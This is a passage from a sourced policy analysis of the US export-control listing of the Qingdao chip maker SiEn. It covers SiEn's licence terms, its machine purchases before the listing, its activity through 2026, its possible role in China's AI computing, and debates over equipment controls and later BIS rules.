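BIS gave Footnote 5 to nine of the newly listed organisations and to seven that were already on the list. These sixteen include all five factories in the SIA's 2023 presentation. That may mean that the SIA was right about them, or that officials worked from its list, as Bloomberg's sources suggested. SiEn's Footnote 5 means that the committee considered it either involved in advanced-node chips or at risk of becoming involved. SiCarrier doesn't have the footnote, although its tie to Huawei looks much closer. It makes tools, and Footnote 5 is for organisations that develop or make the chips.

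The marked factories did not all get the same terms:

| Factory | Change in December 2024 | How BIS treats licence applications |
|---|---|---|
| SiEn | Added, with Footnote 5 | Presumption of denial for everything |
| SwaySure | Added, with Footnote 5 | Presumption of denial, but case by case for less sensitive goods |
| Pengxinxu | Added, with Footnote 5 | Same as SwaySure |
| Wuhan Xinxin (XMC) | Added, with Footnote 5 | General review standards; some older equipment needs no individual licence |
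| PXW | Already listed; Footnote 5 added | Presumption of denial |
| SMIC | Already listed; Footnote 5 added | Presumption of denial, but case by case for 8-inch equipment going to an 8-inch plant |

For SwaySure and Pengxinxu, the presumption of denial covers a specified set of machines, including advanced tools for deposition, etching and lithography (printing circuit patterns on the wafer). BIS decides case by case on everything else. A supplier might therefore get a licence to send SwaySure a replacement part for an older American machine, but would probably be refused one to send the same part to SiEn.

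BIS did not explain why it gave SiEn harsher terms than the two Shenzhen companies. The difference is odd given what was public at the time, because the congressional committee had made a stronger case against the Shenzhen companies in its letter.

Officials may have believed that SiEn was closer than the two Shenzhen factories to making advanced-node chips, which would fit Nikkei's report of 14 nm test production two weeks later. American suppliers may also have had more business with the Shenzhen factories and persuaded BIS to restrict those factories less. Both explanations are guesses.

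On paper, it is harder to get a licence for SiEn's oldest line than for a similar line at SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, even though SMIC had made the 7 nm processor in Huawei's Mate 60. BIS will consider applications for equipment for SMIC's 8-inch plants. It made no such allowance for SiEn, which began with an 8-inch line for power chips, well short of the US threshold.

Chang had founded SMIC, and the same rule lists another of his companies, the wafer maker Zing. BIS added Zing and three related companies in Shanghai as part of the group of 110 that it accused of aiding work on military chips. Zing did not get Footnote 5. BIS did not mention Chang, and it gave different grounds for Zing and SiEn. Their appearance in the same rule probably reflects how many Chinese chip companies he started, so the overlap adds nothing to the case that SiEn works for Huawei.

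### Reactions and later changes

China's commerce ministry called the new American controls economic coercion. China then banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricted graphite exports, as Holland & Knight (2024) reported. Chipmakers use gallium and germanium, and antimony goes into products such as ammunition and flame retardants. China was responding to the American measures as a whole, and its response provides no information about SiEn. The company did not reply to questions Nikkei sent later that month.

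FEOC Platform's *Si'En Qingdao Co. Ltd* includes a copy of SiEn's record with the same five aliases, two addresses and licence requirement as the original entry, including Footnote 5. The copy is undated and leaves out the review policy, so it can't show whether BIS has changed SiEn's terms. It also wrongly lists SiEn as being under Treasury sanctions, because the site matched it with a different Qingdao company.

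The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) corrected typographical errors in eleven Chinese entries in September 2025. These corrections would not change the restrictions on SiEn, even if its entry was one of the eleven.

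## What happened before and after the listing

### Buying machines before December 2024

BIS listed SiEn a little over 15 months after Bloomberg reported the SIA's warning, and at least 19 months after the SIA gave its members the presentation. Throughout that time SiEn could buy most American machines for chips at 28 nm or above without a licence, and it had new money from the shareholder that joined in April 2023. From March 2024 it also had a reason to hurry, because Bloomberg had named it as a company that BIS might blacklist. *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Urge Action Against Huawei's Clandestine Chip Network* (2024), from the House Select Committee on the CCP, was a further hint on 16 October, less than seven weeks before the listing.

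*Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, lists SiEn among five Chinese chip makers that were top-thirty customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker from 2022 to 2024. The others were SwaySure, PST, SMIC's Beijing operation and the memory maker YMTC. McGuire took this from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in October 2025. Applied Materials, KLA, Lam Research, ASML and Tokyo Electron gave the committee information about their sales for it. This is the best public evidence on SiEn's purchases because it comes from the companies that sold the machines.

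SiEn's place in the top thirty may not mean much, though. The committee's summary ranks some other restricted companies among the toolmakers' top 30 customers in China, so McGuire's ranking is probably limited to China too. It also covers three years at once, so we can't tell from it how much SiEn bought after the warning. McGuire doesn't say how much SiEn spent, but the company's registered capital of about $1.4 billion allows a rough guess. McGuire estimates that machines make up 70–80% of the cost of an advanced factory, so SiEn might have spent around $1 billion on them over several years, or more if it borrowed. By comparison, the five toolmakers sold China $38 billion of equipment and services in 2024 alone.

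The committee suspected that some suppliers had turned to companies like SiEn because BIS had not yet listed those companies. It wrote that between 2023 and 2024 Lam "may have shifted some sales" from restricted customers to substitutes that BIS restricted only later, "potentially December 2024". All About Industries' *Chinese chip manufacturers acquired 2024 manufacturing technology worth 38 billion US dollars* names SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn as the three companies that became major customers before BIS listed them.

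These purchases may all have been legal. The committee did not look for illegal activity and accused no toolmaker of any, and ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* reported that the $38 billion of purchases broke no law. Selling an ordinary machine to an unlisted company is not a violation just because BIS lists the company later. The sale would have been a violation if an American supplier had shipped the machine without a licence, knowing that it was for 14 nm production or that SiEn would pass it on to Huawei. Nikkei's account of 14 nm trials makes it worth investigating whether suppliers knew about such production. But a supplier could rely on what SiEn told it unless the order looked suspicious.

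If BIS had listed SiEn in autumn 2023, without Footnote 5, SiEn would probably have lost many American machines and parts but could have placed some of the orders elsewhere. According to McGuire, overseas subsidiaries of American companies could sell certain equipment to some listed factories without a licence until BIS closed the gap in December 2024. Dutch and Japanese companies were also taking over business that American companies had to refuse. From 2022 to 2024, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from Chinese customers off limits to American firms more than tripled, while their total revenue from China grew by half.

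### SiEn since the listing

Little is public about SiEn's business in 2025 and 2026, and most of it comes from local media in the city that owns the company. One outside source is SEMI, the trade body for makers of chip equipment and materials. In its forecast for 2025, SEMI named SiEn, SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip as foundries "investing heavily" in new capacity, but it gave no figure for SiEn.

In October 2026, the city newspaper 青岛日报's *近三年产业营收保持30%增速 青岛集成电路产业聚链成势* (2026) described SiEn as running both its 8-inch and 12-inch lines. SiEn could make processors and chips for power management, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and radio, and had qualified to make chips for cars. Work on a SiEn innovation centre had begun on 21 September. The article also reported that Qingdao's wafer output rose 60.7% in the first half of 2026. SiEn presumably accounts for a good part of that, but the figure is for the whole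 city.

On 12 November 2026 SiEn held a conference for customers, which the local site Qingdao News covered. It presented three processes: one for power chips, one for chips that mix analogue, digital and high-voltage circuits, and the X series, the first logic process it had announced. SiEn advertised the X series for everything from consumer devices to cloud computing, said that all three processes were ready for mass production, and offered capacity to the whole industry. That offer sounds much like what a plain foundry does, although Chang had insisted that SiEn was not one.

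Qingdao News doesn't give a node for the X series. This is odd for an event aimed at chip designers, who need to know the node before almost anything else, although SiEn may well have told them privately. Wi-Fi chips and simple processors would fit the 40 to 28 nm that SiEn planned for its 12-inch line in 2021, but a company on the Entity List would also have good reason to keep quiet about 14 nm. The conference therefore makes it more likely that SiEn has a working logic line, but gives little evidence on whether Nikkei was right about 14 nm.

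Neither local report gives SiEn's own output, revenue or profit, or says where it now gets its machines. SiEn has clearly survived the listing, which is unsurprising because a factory keeps the equipment it has already installed. More wafers in 2026 could simply mean that SiEn had finished setting up machines it bought in 2023 and 2024. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the companion rule behind Footnote 5, was meant to impair the production of advanced-node chips, so growth in power chips would not mean that the controls had failed in their purpose.

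### How other factories fared

Fujian Jinhua, another of the five factories in the SIA's presentation, fared much worse. BIS listed it in 2018, when it was still preparing for mass production, and McGuire says it nearly went out of business. SiEn had been producing for more than three years when BIS listed it. The comparison suggests that a listing does the most damage before a factory has its machines, which is the best argument that the 15 months mattered.

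SMIC had far more equipment and experience when BIS listed it in 2020, and it has continued to advance. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that China still could not make logic chips better than 7 nm at scale. In December the analysis firm TechInsights found that SMIC had made the processor in a new Huawei phone with a process denser than its 7 nm one but still much less dense than TSMC's 5 nm. A single phone chip is little evidence of SMIC's costs or yields.

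SwaySure, which BIS listed on the same day as SiEn, may be expanding. Li (2026), in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*, reported in July that Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government were planning a 12-inch memory plant in Shenzhen. The plant would need hundreds of machines that SwaySure can no longer easily buy from America, but the partners evidently expect to get them somewhere. No comparable report describes Huawei and SiEn planning a plant together since the listing.

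The memory maker ChangXin (CXMT), which Bloomberg had named as a possible target in March 2024, was still not on the Entity List in November 2025. By September 2026 it was mass-producing DRAM with a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated lines in the memory array) of 11.95 nm, according to 上海证券报's *长鑫科技第五代技术平台正式量产，大容量LPDDR5X来了* (2026). The US threshold for advanced DRAM is 18 nm. ChangXin was years ahead of SwaySure to begin with, so its lead can't simply be credited to staying off the list.

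### What SiEn could add to China's AI computing

AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large models, need a large logic chip with very many transistors. Current accelerators use logic chips made at 7 nm or smaller nodes, with high-bandwidth memory packaged beside them. SiEn isn't known to make either part. AI servers also contain many power chips, which SiEn can make, but many other Chinese factories can make them too, so cutting off SiEn's supply would hardly slow any AI programme.

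A 14 nm line would be more useful. Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2017, the V100, used a refined version of TSMC's 16 nm process, so AI accelerators can be made at that level. They would be large and use a lot of power by today's standards, and a developer would need many more of them to do the same work as current chips. China is short of computing power even with 7 nm chips. McGuire put its best AI chip at 20% of the processing power of the best American one, and expected Huawei's best to fall to 4% of Nvidia's by the end of 2027. Accelerators from a pilot line in Qingdao would not reduce that shortage much.

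SiEn could also help indirectly, by taking orders that now occupy better factories. If Huawei moved its power or Wi-Fi chips from SMIC to SiEn, SMIC would free up only old lines that can't make AI chips without a lot of new equipment. But SMIC's 14 nm and 7 nm processes share many machines, so if SiEn took over 14 nm orders, SMIC could use more of those machines for 7 nm accelerators. The indirect route therefore depends on SiEn reaching 14 nm too, at a decent yield and volume, and Nikkei reported only trial production.

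Meanwhile, the US has loosened its controls on finished AI chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. That January, an American company had a better chance of getting a licence to sell a powerful AI chip to a Chinese buyer than to sell a spare pump to SiEn. One argument for this difference is that China can't use an H200 to make more chips. But a few thousand H200s would add more to China's computing power than anything SiEn is known to make.

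### Do equipment controls work?

McGuire thinks the export controls work and that the United States should widen them. Chinese logic chips went from two generations behind the leaders in 2019 to three behind by 2025. A factory with only Chinese machines could probably make nothing better than 90 nm. McGuire worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department and is not a neutral judge of them, but the argument about machines is strong in SiEn's case, because a company trying to go from 28 to 14 nm needs tools that Chinese suppliers can't yet match.

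There is less direct evidence that the December 2024 measures worked. McGuire points out that American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted factories in the three months afterwards. The committee found only a slight decrease in sales by non-American toolmakers, using figures that ran to March and April 2025. Sales might have dipped in those months anyway if factories had stocked up beforehand.

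McGuire's main proposal is to restrict all machines that can process 12-inch wafers, whichever Chinese company wants them, instead of trying to pick out the dangerous factories. This would have covered SiEn's 12-inch line without anyone having to find out what Huawei was doing there. It would also have applied to every Chinese factory that makes ordinary chips on 12-inch wafers, but not to SiEn's 8-inch line. The major toolmakers get about 40% of their revenue from China, so the restriction would cost them heavily, and even more if Japan and the Netherlands refused to join and kept selling.

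Masashi Umehara is more pessimistic about lists in *Huawei's 'Spare Tyre 2.0' and the Limits of US Sanctions*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. He counts about 160 Huawei-related organisations on the Entity List by October 2025. Huawei reportedly wants to work with 2,000 Chinese companies and make its supply chain 70% self-sufficient by 2028. If the United States lists one supplier, another can take over its work, so Umehara thinks the list is close to the limit of its usefulness.

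This is truer of trading companies than of chip factories. Someone can register a new front company in days, but SiEn took more than three years after its founding to produce its first wafers. McGuire names several unlisted factories tied to Huawei, some of them across the street from listed ones, which supports Umehara's point in Shenzhen, but none of them is in Qingdao. SiEn's case does support Umehara in how hard the company was to identify. It belonged to a city, it wasn't a Huawei spin-off, and its shareholder records would not have revealed its link to Huawei.

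Umehara proposes that a small group of supplier countries control extremely pure materials and chemicals as well as machines. Factories use up these materials and chemicals, so controlling them could affect lines that SiEn has already equipped. Footnote 5 covers equipment, so it does not restrict these supplies. But materials of that purity matter most for advanced chips, and SiEn could probably keep making power chips with Chinese materials.

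A third view is that the controls help Chinese toolmakers gain customers. There are signs of this in Qingdao. The city's newspaper says several toolmakers, including Piotech, have set up there to test domestic machines on nearby production lines. Machines from SiCarrier, a Huawei-linked toolmaker in Shenzhen, are in use at a number of Chinese factories, according to the financial news site 金融界's *2026湾芯展深圳开幕，Chip 2025中国芯片科学十大进展发布* (2026). Neither report names SiEn as a buyer, but a factory that can't get American machines is very likely trying Chinese ones.

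As the House committee points out, China set targets for home-made chip equipment in 2015, long before most of the restrictions. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, and China would have subsidised them in any case. But a listing can make a factory buy an inferior machine, which subsidies can't easily do while a better one is for sale. For SiEn the effect probably varies by line. Chinese machines are close to good enough for old power chips, so restrictions on the 8-inch line give Chinese toolmakers practice and revenue while doing little for American security. At 14 nm the same restrictions could delay SiEn by years. BIS presumes it will deny licences for both lines, but it could get most of the benefit while giving SiEn the softer terms it gave SMIC for 8-inch equipment.

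### The 50% ownership rule

In September 2025 BIS tried to make the list harder to evade by automatically extending its restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations. Six weeks later Washington suspended the rule in a trade deal with Beijing, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) explains. China in turn suspended new controls on rare earths and agreed to license exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, the metals it had withheld after the December 2024 rules. BIS (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless extended. Whether the rule has since come back into force is unconfirmed.

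The rule would not have applied to SiEn before December 2024, even if it had existed then. In 2023, shareholders that appear to belong to the city of Qingdao, which is not on the Entity List, held more than 77% of SiEn. Even if Huawei had secretly owned all the rest, it would have had less than half the stake the rule requires. For the same reason, the rule would not apply to many of Huawei's other partners, including HHCK and Vertilite, in which KrASIA reported that Huawei held only small stakes.

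Now that SiEn is on the list, the rule would also apply SiEn's restrictions to a new company it set up for its next factory, from the company's first day, if SiEn kept at least half the shares. The city could avoid this by owning the new company directly. A test based on Huawei's help or orders would fit SiEn better than one based on shares, but suppliers can look up shareholders much more easily than they can find out who advises a factory's engineers.

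### The November 2026 foundry rule

The newest American rule deals with a different disguise, since a Chinese company that can't order AI chips from a foreign foundry may order them through a shell company in a third country. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The requirements are lighter for chips from designers that BIS has approved, and BIS (2026) gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval.

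The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it leaves foundries and packagers fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers without that status. In the Korean trade press, 이 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that BIS had sharply cut back a fast track for chips that went through approved packagers, and described worries about harm to Korean companies. The rule also requires licences for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) presented the whole rule as a way to stop customers getting around the chip controls by renting computers abroad.

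None of this affects which machines SiEn can buy. The foundry provisions require checks on who is behind an order for chips, but the worry about SiEn was who was behind its orders for machines. A supplier selling an etching machine to an unlisted Chinese factory still has no equivalent duty to presume the worst. The new rule may even make SiEn more valuable to Huawei, because Huawei has a greater need for Chinese factories that might one day make advanced chips when those chips or computing power are harder to get abroad.
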